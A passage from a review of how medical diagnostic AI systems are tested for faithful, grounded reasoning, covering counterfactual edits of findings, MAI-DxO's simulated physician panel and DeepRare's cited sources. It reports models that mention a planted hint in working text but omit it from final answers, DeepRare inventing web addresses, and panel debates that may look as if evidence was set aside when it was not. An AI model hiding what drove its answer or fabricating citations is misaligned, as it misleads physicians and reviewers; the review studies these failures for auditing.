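Many reasoning models produce a long working text before a shorter answer for the user, and they may mention a hint only in the working text. In a cruder keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Afolabi and colleagues examined only the short explanations that came with the answers, so we cannot tell from their near-zero rates for ChatGPT and Gemini whether any earlier working text mentioned the hint. A physician who sees only the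 final answer would miss most of these references, and so would a later reviewer if the hospital had not saved the working text.

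## Experiments that vary the patient's findings

Researchers can also ignore the model's explanation, vary the patient's findings and record which ones change the diagnosis. This shows which findings a faithful explanation would have to mention, and it can reveal findings that change a diagnosis when they should not. It cannot measure faithfulness, because there is no explanation to check.

### Scoring every combination of findings

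Removing one finding at a time is misleading when several findings point to the same disease, as in the invented scoring program for pneumonia. Liao and colleagues therefore hid findings in combination. They split each case into evidence units, such as a symptom, a test result, an item of history or a statement that something is absent. They then selected six or eight units per case and hid them in every possible combination. Eight units give 256 combinations, from all visible to all hidden.

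For each combination, the model received the same lettered list of candidate diagnoses and had to answer with one letter. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to every letter, not just the letter it chose. They write s_T(c) for the logarithm of the probability of diagnosis c when the model sees only the set of findings T. The margin of a diagnosis d is its score minus the score of its strongest rival:

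v_d(T) = s_T(d) − max s_T(c), taken over all candidates c other than d

A margin of 0 means that the model assigns equal probability to d and its strongest rival. With natural logarithms, a margin of 1 means that the model assigns d about 2.7 times the probability of that rival, and a margin of 3 means about 20 times.

The interaction of a set of findings S is the part of the margin that the findings produce only together:

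I_d(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v_d(T), summed over all subsets T of S

|S| and |T| are the numbers of findings in each set. For two findings, the formula reduces to the margin with both, minus the margin with each one alone, plus the margin with neither. For example, the margin for pneumonia might be 0 with neither crackles nor rapid breathing, 1 with crackles alone, 0.5 with rapid breathing alone and 3 with both. The interaction is then 3 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 1.5, which is half of the final margin. The separate effects of the two findings make up the rest.

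Overlapping findings give a negative interaction. If the margin were 0 with neither finding, 2 with either one alone, and 2.5 with both, the interaction would be 2.5 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −1.5.

An experiment in *ProMed* (2025) supports testing facts in combination. The researchers added irrelevant facts, such as the patient's zodiac sign, to 100 MedQA cases and compared two ways of ranking all the facts by importance. Removing one fact at a time ranked a clinically relevant fact first in 80% of cases. The Shapley value, which averages each fact's contribution over many combinations, did so in 96%.

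A large interaction can be correct, because the role of a finding depends on the diagnosis. A rash, for example, supports lupus but has no bearing on a groin hernia. Liao and colleagues distinguish five roles: a finding may support the diagnosis, support a competing diagnosis, count against the diagnosis or report an absence, change the background risk, or be probably irrelevant. A program used these roles to label each interaction and flagged it as suspicious if, for example, an absent symptom increased support for a disease.

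### Legitimate conflicts and misused absences

Liao and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, four of them specialised in medicine. The 900 cases came from three datasets: 500 from DDXPlus, which lists symptoms and history in structured fields, and 200 each from CupCase and MedCase, which describe cases as narratives.

Conflict between diagnoses accounted for 47.1% of total interaction strength in DDXPlus, 45.8% in CupCase and 52.2% in MedCase. Plausible support for the correct diagnosis made up most of the rest. The conflict is mostly what a physician would want, since evidence for pneumonia should lower the margin for asthma. The program assigned these labels, so the claim that the conflicts are legitimate depends on a small check in which medical reviewers judged 36 of 40 sampled conflicts valid and four questionable.

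Those 40 were part of a sample of 130 strong interactions from DDXPlus. Five reviewers judged each one without knowing which model had produced it or how the program had labelled it. They found 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. All 11 invalid interactions were among the 20 that the program had flagged for misuse of negated or absent findings. The reviewers considered the other nine valid, so the program's flag alone was an unreliable sign that an interaction was invalid.

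Testing single findings recovered none of the 11 errors, and testing pairs recovered four. Testing combinations of up to three findings recovered all 11, but this was guaranteed because the reviewers' sample came from that analysis. The comparison shows that simpler tests miss some errors, but it doesn't show that combinations of three are enough to find them all.

Several invalid interactions involved the statement "no recent travel". Besides asthma attacks, it increased support for allergic sinusitis and for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves. A negative finding can legitimately raise a diagnosis's margin by making its strongest rival less likely, as a lack of travel would if that rival were malaria. But the reviewers could see the list of candidates and found no such justification.

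The travel statement rarely determined the diagnosis. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the statement from complete cases, marked it as unspecified or reversed it. These edits substantially affected the result in 11.6% of tests on cases where the statement had previously seemed influential, compared with 5.6% on cases where it had not.

Interactions between findings can differ from the findings' effects in a complete case because the formula compares cases in which most of the selected findings are hidden. For example, descriptions of a rash combined with abdominal pain to increase support for an inguinal hernia, but deleting the rash from the complete case raised the hernia's margin by 2.25, probably because the rash had supported a competing diagnosis.

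A family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, had a much larger effect. Removing it from one case lowered Qwen2.5-7B's margin for that disease by 9.50. This means the disease's probability relative to its nearest rival fell by a factor of about 13,000, although the diagnosis stayed the same. BioMistral-7B's margin fell by 6.13, and its diagnosis changed. Family history is relevant here, but the phrase also names one of the answer options, so the models may have matched the words instead of accounting for the inherited risk.

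Deletion itself caused some of the suspicious results. When the researchers replaced a finding with "not specified" instead of deleting it, BioMistral's suspicious interactions fell from 1.38 to 0.15 per case, while Qwen's fell only slightly, from 2.38 to 2.17.

The researchers deliberately included many strong and suspicious examples among the 130 interactions, so the 11 invalid ones do not give an error rate. Across all DDXPlus cases, apparent misuse of negated findings made up only about 2% of interaction strength. The models were small and chose from a fixed list of diagnoses. The method requires the probability of every option, which many commercial services do not provide.

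### Negation in other systems

Language models also have difficulty with negation outside medicine. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that most models completed positive statements almost perfectly but did significantly worse on negated ones. Negation shifted the models' probabilities in a consistent direction, but often not far enough to change the answer.

*CXR-ContraBench* (2026) tested two small models that read chest X-rays, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The models sometimes chose an option saying a finding was absent when it was present. The errors persisted with other phrasings, such as "No evidence of X", although the researchers had suspected that the literal wording "No X" might be responsible.

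The mistake can also occur before a model weighs any evidence. *NSIDDx* (2026), a diagnostic system for clinics with few resources, converts symptoms into terms from a standard medical vocabulary. In 26 cases, the conversion marked a symptom as present when the patient had explicitly denied it, and the system then counted it as positive evidence. A reviewer could catch this by comparing the extracted terms with the original note, if the system saved both.

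### Changing the answer options

Researchers who cannot see a commercial model's probabilities can still change a question and compare the answers. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) kept the patient's findings the same and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 MedQA questions. A model that had worked out the original answer from the findings should choose the new option, because the original answer is no longer listed.

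All six models did worse. The two reasoning models fell least, DeepSeek-R1 from 93% to 84% and o3-mini from 96% to 79%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 88% to 62%, Gemini 2.0 Flash from 93% to 59%, GPT-4o from 85% to 49% and Llama-3.3-70B from 81% to 43%.

Bedi and colleagues interpret the decline as evidence of pattern matching. But the new question is also harder, because the model must reject every specific option instead of finding the best one. Physicians might do worse on it too, but the study did not test them. All six models are also well behind today's best models.

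Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested 14 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when they withheld the answer options. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, since a question that asks "which of the following" can have several reasonable answers without the list. But the options give the models information that a real patient's record would not.

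Models may also score highly because they have memorised the questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four, but their accuracy held up on the others. Memorisation therefore seems unlikely to explain most of their success.

### Counterfactual patients

A more direct test changes the findings so that the correct diagnosis changes too. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of cases this way from DDXPlus. They started with patients for whom two diagnoses were almost equally probable. A language model then replaced the findings that favoured the first disease with findings that favoured the second, and left the rest of the case unchanged. Four physicians checked 1,500 pairs and accepted 96.1%.

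The main measure, the Bias Trap Rate, covers only pairs whose original case the model diagnosed correctly. It is the share of those pairs in which the model kept the old diagnosis for the edited case. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| Model | Original cases solved | Kept the old diagnosis | Gave the new diagnosis | Gave another answer |
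|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |

All three models kept the old diagnosis more often than they switched to the new one. This is stronger evidence than an unchanged answer after a deletion, because the remaining findings no longer justified the original diagnosis. However, the cases were unusually difficult, as the low scores on the originals show.

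Chen and colleagues also conclude that stronger models are more susceptible, because some weak models had lower trap rates. But each model's trap rate covers only the original cases it solved, so the rates for different models cover different cases. GPT-5 diagnosed both cases correctly in 15.8% of all pairs, more than any other model without an added agent system.

*MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) uses 217 pairs of cases about pregnancy, childbirth and children, which a three-member medical team wrote in the words of a patient or parent. To write the second case in each pair, the team changed as few details of the first as possible, such as the timing of a symptom, its severity or a risk factor. GPT-5.4 failed 25.6% of the edited cases whose originals it had solved, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 25.8%.

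Adewuyi and colleagues attribute such failures to fixation on the first diagnosis, but their failure rate includes all wrong answers, not just those that repeat that diagnosis. GPT-5.4 failed on 25.6% of the edited cases, which is not much more than the 22.6% of original cases it missed.

The detailed results for GPT-4o, which used an added system for searching medical references, support the same conclusion. It failed 60 of the 167 edited cases whose originals it had solved and 18 of the 50 whose originals it had missed, or 36% of each group. Fixation should have raised the failure rate in the first group, although better knowledge of those topics would have lowered it. The edited cases may simply have been harder than the originals.

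Models sometimes respond appropriately to a change in the findings. *DeVisE* (2025) edited the vital signs in hospital notes from MIMIC-IV, and the models' predictions consistently moved in the medically expected direction, although some models were much more sensitive to the edits than others. A worse vital sign usually makes a patient look sicker whatever the disease, whereas the paired cases require a model to change its diagnosis.

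Researchers have also written or selected cases in which a familiar pattern is misleading. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who takes a blood thinner, which suggests a brain bleed, but was born without a brain. Five physicians averaged 66% on 100 such questions, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025.

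*ClinEdge* (2026) reports a similar weakness in more recent systems. The best of the seven systems passed only 8 of 32 real cases, which physicians had chosen because each had a feature they expected to defeat pattern matching. Every case also included medical images, so some failures may have come from misreading an image rather than misjudging the findings. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems chose the same wrong option, so a second model's agreement would have been weak evidence that an answer was correct.

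### Changing the order of the findings

The order of the findings can also matter. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, studied triage, in which a nurse assigns an emergency patient an urgency level from 1 to 5. They had six models assign a level at five points in 425 simulated nurse-patient conversations. They scored agreement with the true level using a measure where 0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement, and large errors count more than small ones.

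Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.70 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.59 when given a complete written record. In a sample of 50 conversations, where the models could choose when to decide, they scored 0.22 and 0.28, respectively. Three expert clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94 on the same conversations.

Deleting the opening exchange, in which the patient gives the main complaint, shifted agreement by 0.02 to 0.21. Deleting later exchanges made almost no difference. Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the main complaint. However, an overall agreement score can stay the same while individual answers change, so this result doesn't show that the models ignored the later exchanges. In the four open models, the later exchanges reduced the probability of the true level by a factor of roughly two to six.

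In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) presented 1,050 published cases to nine open models, one finding at a time. After each finding, the model could wait or commit to one of ten diagnoses. Rearranging the early findings changed the outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of cases, depending on the model.

Part of this effect arises because a model that commits to a diagnosis early never receives the later findings, so a new order gives it different evidence. But outcomes also differed when a model had received all the evidence it needed in both orders, even though it gave each of the ten diagnoses nearly the same probability in both. Order therefore affected the decision to commit as well as the assessment of the evidence.

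Feng and colleagues also inserted a weak or strong version of a misleading finding into 318 cases. When they inserted it early, the strong version reduced accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points more than the weak one. Some change in the model's diagnosis is reasonable, since a strong sign of another disease is evidence for that disease. It is more worrying that merely repeating a finding, compared with adding irrelevant text, changed the model's next response in 5.5% to 34.4% of cases.

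### Asking a model what would change its answer

A physician might ask which change in the patient would lead to another diagnosis. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, put this question to the six models from their earlier ablation study. Each model had to make the smallest realistic edit that would turn a particular alternative answer into the correct one, then answer the edited question.

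In a successful example, MedGemma-27B changed a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which correctly raised the dose of a blood thinner from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In a failed example, GPT-4o-mini changed the sex of a patient with signs of Crohn's disease from male to female, but its answer stayed the same.

Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid, though MedGemma succeeded 63.3% of the time. The task may sometimes have been impossible, because the researchers took the first different option as the target, whether or not a small change could make it correct. Language models judged the results, and no clinician checked them.

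The same study added a sentence giving the patient's race and sex, which changed 20.3% of answers. Much of this effect could come from the added text alone rather than from bias, because harmless paraphrases changed about 22% of these models' answers in the earlier study.

Developers can also build such questions into the diagnostic process. In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), specialist agents alter selected findings and compare how the changes affect the competing diagnoses before the system chooses one. This could give a reviewer a record of which findings the diagnosis depended on, but deletion, chance and wording would cause the same problems there as they do in experiments.

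## Tests of multi-agent systems: panels of models and linked sources

Developers build multi-agent pipelines mainly to improve accuracy, but the extra steps also give a reader more to inspect than a single answer does. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a panel of simulated physicians, produces a discussion and a record of the tests it ordered. DeepRare, which researchers in Shanghai built for rare diseases, searches the medical literature and links its diagnoses to sources.

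### A panel played by one model

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in which a single language model plays five physicians. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely conditions, with probabilities, and updates it after each finding. Dr. Test-Chooser selects up to three tests per round that best distinguish between the leading candidates. Dr. Challenger looks for contradictory evidence and for fixation on an early guess, and proposes tests that could refute the leading diagnosis. Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests, and Dr. Checklist checks that test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent. After a debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, commits to a diagnosis.

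For the 81-year-old with confusion, Dr. Hypothesis might put pneumonia at 50%, a urinary infection at 25% and a reaction to the sleeping pill at 15%. Dr. Test-Chooser would propose a chest X-ray and a urine test. Dr. Challenger might object that she has no fever or cough, and that the nurse's note has made pneumonia look more likely than it is. Dr. Stewardship might put off the head scan until the results of the cheaper tests are back. A physician reading this exchange would see which alternatives the panel considered and why it ordered each test, information that a two-sentence explanation usually leaves out.

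The researchers tested the panel on 304 consecutive case conferences that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The journal chooses these cases because they are difficult and instructive. Most earlier tests gave a model the whole case at once. In *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, Lapid (2026) quotes Dominic King, the head of Microsoft AI's health unit, criticizing that approach: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." MAI-DxO therefore starts with two or three sentences. In one case it was told only that a 52-year-old man in Argentina had a fever, failing lungs with shadows on the scan, and an unusually high share of red cells in his blood.

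A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full published case, including the diagnosis, and reveals a finding only on request. It rejects vague requests such as "blood work", so the panel must order a specific test, such as a complete blood count. It also withholds interpretations and hints.

Physicians and models often asked for results that the published article did not contain. The gatekeeper at first replied "Not Available", but participants could infer from this that they were departing from what the patient's real physicians had done. Nori and colleagues then had it invent plausible results and present them exactly like real ones. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, both real and invented. They flagged eight as possibly problematic and concluded after discussion that none had revealed the diagnosis.

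The invented results make grounding harder to check. The panel could cite a normal liver test that nobody performed on the patient, and a reader with only the transcript could not tell. Because the gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis, the results it invents could also be biased towards the right answer, too slightly to notice in any single reply.

Every test has a price, which discourages the panel from ordering everything. A physician visit costs $300 and covers any number of questions until the panel orders a test. A language model converts each test into US billing codes, which the system looks up in a large American health system's 2023 price list. The lookup worked for more than 98% of tests, and a model estimated the remaining prices. Nori and colleagues call the totals first-order approximations because they leave out costs such as patients' travel and physicians' reporting time.

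Another model, OpenAI's o3, graded the final diagnoses on a five-point scale. A diagnosis counted as correct if it scored at least 4, meaning that the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with the correct diagnosis. In the main runs o3 also simulated the panel, so it was grading its own work, but this does not seem to have inflated the scores. Microsoft's physicians graded 112 of the diagnoses themselves and disagreed with o3 on five. In four of those, they thought o3's grade was too low. However, o3 graded only the final diagnosis, so a panel could get the top score even if its debate contained many errors.

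### The comparison with physicians

The preprint compared MAI-DxO with 21 physicians in the United States and Britain, who had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The physicians questioned the same gatekeeper through a text chat, with no limit on time or tests, and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. They saw only the 56 most recent cases, which the developers had set aside until the design was final.

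| Who diagnosed | Cases | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians without reference tools | 56 | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 304 | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 304 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 as a panel, with a budget | 304 | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 as a panel, no budget | 304 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several o3 panels combined | 304 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The different case sets probably do not explain the gap, because the AI systems did slightly better on the 56 recent cases than on all 304. The physicians' working conditions matter more. They could not consult search engines, textbooks or colleagues, since a search might have turned up the published case. They were also generalists working alone on cases they would normally refer to a specialist. Even the best physician, at 41%, scored below GPT-4o.

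*Science* published the peer-reviewed version on 22 October 2026, with a fairer comparison that included physicians using textbooks and online sources. MAI-DxO solved 83% of the complex cases, while physicians solved 22% without these references and 36% with them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). References narrowed the gap from 61 percentage points to 47. The study still did not include specialists or teams of physicians.

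The new version also added more ordinary emergency cases, addressing a weakness that Nori and colleagues had acknowledged in the preprint, where every patient had a serious and unusual condition. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, identifies the source of these cases as MIMIC-IV-ED, the emergency department counterpart of the MIMIC-IV hospital database. MAI-DxO scored 80% on them and physicians scored 47%.

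These tests are still simulations with stored records, so they do not show whether patients would fare better. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians working independently. Because the MIMIC records come from the same hospital, the study will be a better test of whether results hold for live patients than of whether they hold at a new hospital.

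### How much the panel added

Most of MAI-DxO's accuracy comes from the underlying model. In the preprint, o3 alone solved 78.6% of the cases and the panel without a budget solved 81.9%, a difference of about 10 cases out of 304 that was not statistically significant. Weaker models benefited more, and the average gain across models was 11 percentage points. IT之家 notes that the study's own data for the later version also show much of the improvement coming from stronger base models, with the best results from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Begeek's *DxO* (2026), a French news report, adds that the system's gains were limited in emergency cases.

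The panel had a larger effect on cost, reducing o3's average bill by 40% with no budget set. But the prompt for plain o3 contained instructions to ask enough questions and order enough tests, and did not mention money. Some of the saving may come from telling the model to limit spending, which a developer could do in one sentence without simulating five physicians.

Combining several panels raised accuracy to 85.5%, a significant improvement over plain o3. However, the combined panels had several attempts at each case, while plain o3 had one. Letting plain o3 make several attempts and choose among its own answers would show how much of the gain comes from the panel and how much from the extra attempts.

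Nori and colleagues examined cases where the panel and plain o3 disagreed. In one, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Plain o3 suspected a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In the panel's first round, Dr. Hypothesis suggested that the patient might have taken a poison in the hospital. The panel then asked about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis, bringing the total cost to $795.

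This case shows how a panel can help an audit, because a reviewer can see that the question about hand sanitiser came before the expensive tests and that the answer changed the work-up. It is weaker evidence that the roles were responsible for the question, since the researchers picked examples by reading transcripts and o3 might have asked the same question on another run.

### Linking a diagnosis to sources

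*An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepRare, a system designed for diseases that affect fewer than 1 in 2,000 people, many of which a physician may never have seen. DeepRare uses outside documents, whereas a debate between simulated physicians can rely entirely on one model's knowledge. The system has a central language model called the host (DeepSeek-V3 by default), a shared memory, and agents that operate more than 40 specialised tools and databases.

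DeepRare works through a case in five steps:

1. One agent converts the description of the patient into terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of signs and symptoms.
2. Other agents use these terms to search the web for medical documents and a database for similar patients, and run existing diagnostic programs. They store the results in the shared memory.
3. The host writes a first list of possible diseases. If the patient has had genetic sequencing, another agent ranks the patient's gene variants by their likely importance and the host revises the list.
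4. An agent looks up each listed disease under its standard name and collects documents about it.
5. The host checks its list against everything in the memory. If no disease survives, the system goes back and gathers more evidence. Otherwise, it returns a ranked list with reasons and links.

In a hypothetical example, DeepRare could be given the case of the boy with silver hair and recurrent infections from the redaction experiment. It would convert these findings into standard terms and search for patients with the same combination. If the host then listed Chédiak-Higashi syndrome, an agent would fetch documents about that disease, and the host would compare them with the boy's findings. A physician could open the links and read the documents, which is impossible when a model answers purely from training.

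Converting the description to standard terms in step 1 may drop the timing and context of symptoms, so Zhao and colleagues keep the original description for the later steps. Because of this possible loss, a reviewer would need to check the conversion as well as the links, as with *NSIDDx*.

In tests using standard terms alone, DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 57.2% of cases, averaged over several datasets. The best rival, a reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 33.4%. DeepRare's result ranged from 78% on 40 cases taken from research papers to 29% on rare-disease cases from MIMIC-IV. Published cases tend to be typical and well documented, while hospital records are messier. Adding genetic data raised the share of correct first choices from 39.9% to 69.1% for 168 patients at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai. Exomiser, an older program that DeepRare also uses as one of its tools,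 reached 55.9% on the same patients.

Five physicians with at least ten years' experience of rare diseases also diagnosed 163 of the Xinhua cases. They ranked the correct disease first in 54.6% of cases, compared with DeepRare's 64.4%. They could use search engines and reference works but not AI. Like DeepRare, they received only the standard terms, without the patient's story that physicians normally rely on.

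### What the 95.4% figure measured

DeepRare's best-known result is that expert review "achieved 95.4% agreement on its reasoning chains", according to the abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (*Nature*, 2026). The abstract presents this as confirmation that the chains are valid and traceable. A reader could take it to mean that physicians checked the reasoning step by step and endorsed 95.4% of it.

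Ten senior physicians specialising in rare diseases reviewed DeepRare's references for 180 randomly chosen cases, with three physicians assessing each case. They saw the patient's information, DeepRare's diagnoses and its list of references. For each reference, they judged only whether it was reliable and directly relevant to the system's final diagnosis. The researchers averaged the three physicians' scores for each case. Across all cases, the average share of accurate references was 95.4%.

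The figure therefore measures citation accuracy. It doesn't measure how often the three physicians agreed, because the researchers averaged their scores and called the mean a consensus. It also leaves out claims that had no reference, so an explanation with ten claims could score 100% if only one had a reference and that reference was accurate.

A reference can also be relevant when the diagnosis is wrong. On average across the datasets, DeepRare's first three choices omitted the correct disease in about 35% of cases. If the physicians had rejected all the references in such cases, the score could hardly have been much above 65%. Unless the 180 cases were much easier than the rest, the physicians must have accepted many references that supported a wrong diagnosis. The question they answered allowed this, because a good article about lupus is relevant to a diagnosis of lupus even if the patient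 has something else.

Zhao and colleagues describe two kinds of citation error but do not say how common each was. In the first, the system had no real link to an article and invented a plausible web address that led nowhere. In the second, it reached a wrong diagnosis and cited sources unrelated to the patient's true disease. Some references of the second kind should have counted as accurate under the physicians' stated instructions, so the physicians may not all have applied the same standard.

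Invented links are easier to fix than irrelevant references. A program could remove any link in the answer to a page that the system never opened, but someone who knows the disease has to read the references to find the irrelevant ones.

The researchers' review of wrong diagnoses also shows how little good references guarantee. Three specialists classified 200 cases in which the correct disease was missing from DeepRare's first five choices:

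| Main reason for the error | Cases |
|---|---|
| Gave the wrong weight to a finding | 82 |
| Chose a disease with nearly the same signs | 77 |
| Chose a related disease | 31 |
| Stated something medically false | 5 |
| Misused the evidence it had retrieved | 5 |

Only 10 of the 200 errors involved false statements or misused evidence. In the largest group of errors, each statement could be true and well sourced while the conclusion was wrong. For example, DeepRare sometimes gave too much weight to antinuclear antibodies, which occur in many conditions, and too little to a very low level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase, which would have pointed to a specific disease. A physician who checked only the links would have found nothing wrong. To check the diagnosis, the physician would have to ask how strongly each finding favoured one disease over another.

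### Whether the system found the right source and used it

A system that searches for evidence may fail to find the passage that would have settled the diagnosis, or it may find the passage and not use it. The physicians who reviewed DeepRare's references could not reliably detect either problem, because they saw only the references it presented, not those it had missed or left out.

To measure what a search missed, experts would have to list the sources a good search should find for each patient, then count how many the system retrieved. To test whether the system used a cited article, researchers could remove the article or replace it with one on a different disease, then rerun the last step. Redundancy would complicate this test, as it complicates tests that delete findings. Several articles about Chédiak-Higashi syndrome would mention silver hair, so removing one might change nothing.

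This question is more pressing because DeepRare collects documents about each disease in step 4, after the host has put that disease on the list. These documents can't have suggested the diagnosis. They can influence the result only if the host revises its diagnoses in step 5. Otherwise they are citations added after the fact, like the document about Berlin in the example from Wallat and colleagues. The documents and similar patients from step 2 could have suggested the diagnosis, because the host has them before it writes its first list.

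If the final answer marked whether each link was found before or after the diagnosis, a physician could see which links may have prompted it. Links found afterward are still useful for checking the facts.

In DeepRare's ablation experiments, with GPT-4o as the host, Zhao and colleagues added the search for similar cases, the web search and the self-checking step to the plain model, and each improved accuracy. Similar cases helped most where the database contained many of them, while web search and self-checking were more useful for diseases with few precedents. These results are averages over many patients, so we cannot tell from them which source decided a particular diagnosis.

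### Whether more agents improve grounding or only accuracy

DeepRare's added components improved accuracy far more than MAI-DxO's did with a strong model. On five public datasets, GPT-4o ranked the right disease first in 26.1% of cases on its own and in 54.7% as DeepRare's host model. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 27.0% to 56.9%. Changing the host made little difference, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the tools and documents.

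The contrast probably arises because DeepRare's agents supply information that the host lacks, such as records of similar patients and the output of genetic programs. The five physicians in MAI-DxO all have the same knowledge and the same access to the gatekeeper. They may ask better questions than the model would ask alone, but a strong model already asks many of those questions. The number of agents is therefore a poor guide to what a system can do, since one agent with a good database could add more than four agents that differ only in their roles.

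Unlike a panel of models, a system that searches the web could find the published paper a test case came from, unless the developers block that paper. DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 58% of private records from Xinhua Hospital, about the same as its average on the other datasets, so finding published answers is unlikely to explain most of its success.

Neither study shows whether using several agents improves grounding. Nori and colleagues measured final diagnoses and costs, but did not score whether statements in the debate matched what the gatekeeper had revealed. Zhao and colleagues measured reference accuracy only for the complete system. A single model with the same search tools might also have reached 95%, or invented many more links.

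A fair test would give a single model and a multi-agent system the same patients, search tools and number of attempts, then count unsupported claims as well as correct diagnoses. MAI-DxO would suit such a test unusually well because all the panel's information about a patient comes from the opening summary or the gatekeeper's replies. A reviewer could therefore compare each statement in the debate with a short, complete list of findings.

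Adding agents could even make grounding worse. If one agent wrongly writes that the 81-year-old has a fever, the others may treat the fever as an established finding. The final explanation would then cite another agent's statement, and a reviewer would have to trace it back through several agents to discover that nobody had recorded a fever.

### Why agreement between copies of a model is weak evidence

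Agents built on one model learned from the same texts and tend to share the same blind spots. Their agreement on a diagnosis is therefore less reassuring than agreement among several physicians who examine a patient separately and are unlikely to make the same mistake.

Suppose that a model and a second system are each right in 80 of 100 cases and make their mistakes independently. When both are wrong, they have a one-in-four chance of choosing the same wrong diagnosis. Both will be right in 64 cases, and they will share a wrong answer in 1. They agree in 65 cases, and 64 of those answers (98%) are correct.

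Now suppose that the second system is another copy of the first. It repeats the right answer in 76 of the 80 cases that the first copy got right, and it repeats the mistake in 16 of the other 20. It solves the remaining 4, so its accuracy is also 80%. The copies agree in 92 cases, of which 76 (83%) are correct. Agreement with a copy therefore raises the probability of a correct answer from 80% to only 83%, compared with 98% for agreement with an independent system.

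The problem is even greater in a panel like MAI-DxO, because one model writes all the simulated physicians' parts in the same run. It can see Dr. Hypothesis's argument while it writes Dr. Challenger's reply. A unanimous panel is therefore more like one physician who has considered the objections than five physicians who agree.

Combining several separately run panels raised o3's accuracy from 81.9% to 85.5%, presumably because some mistakes occurred by chance in only some runs. Combining runs cannot correct a mistake that the model makes every time, such as a factual error about a rare disease.

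Using models from different developers should make shared mistakes less common but may not eliminate them. The systems in *ClinEdge*, for example, often gave the same wrong answer. Models can also give the same diagnosis but different reasons for it. Those that Bolla and colleagues tested cited largely different concepts even when their answers matched.

DeepRare's self-checking step has a related weakness, because the host that proposed the diseases also decides which to keep. The host reads new documents before deciding, but a search for a named disease returns pages about that disease, and a patient will often match part of the description. To consider alternatives fairly, the system would also have to search for diseases that the host left off its list.

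### What a transcript of a debate can show

MAI-DxO's transcript records each test the panel requested, the result the gatekeeper returned, and what the panel requested next. A reviewer can treat this sequence of events as fact. The transcript also includes the discussion among the panel's five physicians, which is a chain of thought with several speakers and can mislead in the same ways as any other chain of thought.

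Suppose the nurse's note, "pneumonia?", made the panel favour pneumonia from the start. Dr. Challenger might warn against relying on the note, and Dr. Hypothesis might reply that the crackles and X-ray are enough on their own, before the panel diagnoses pneumonia. In the transcript, the panel would appear to have considered the note and set it aside, but the model could still have relied on it throughout, because it can read the note directly each time it writes a word.

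The debate transcript may be more persuasive than an ordinary explanation because readers tend to trust a conclusion that has survived criticism, and the transcript shows them that criticism. But Dr. Challenger is prompted to raise objections, so their presence does not show that the outcome was ever in doubt.

Researchers could test the debate as Lanham and colleagues tested chains of thought, by deleting or strengthening Dr. Challenger's objection and letting the panel continue from that point over many runs. Removing one role for an entire set of cases would show whether that role improves accuracy. Nori and colleagues credit Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger with helping the panel change course, but they base this on their own reading of the transcripts.

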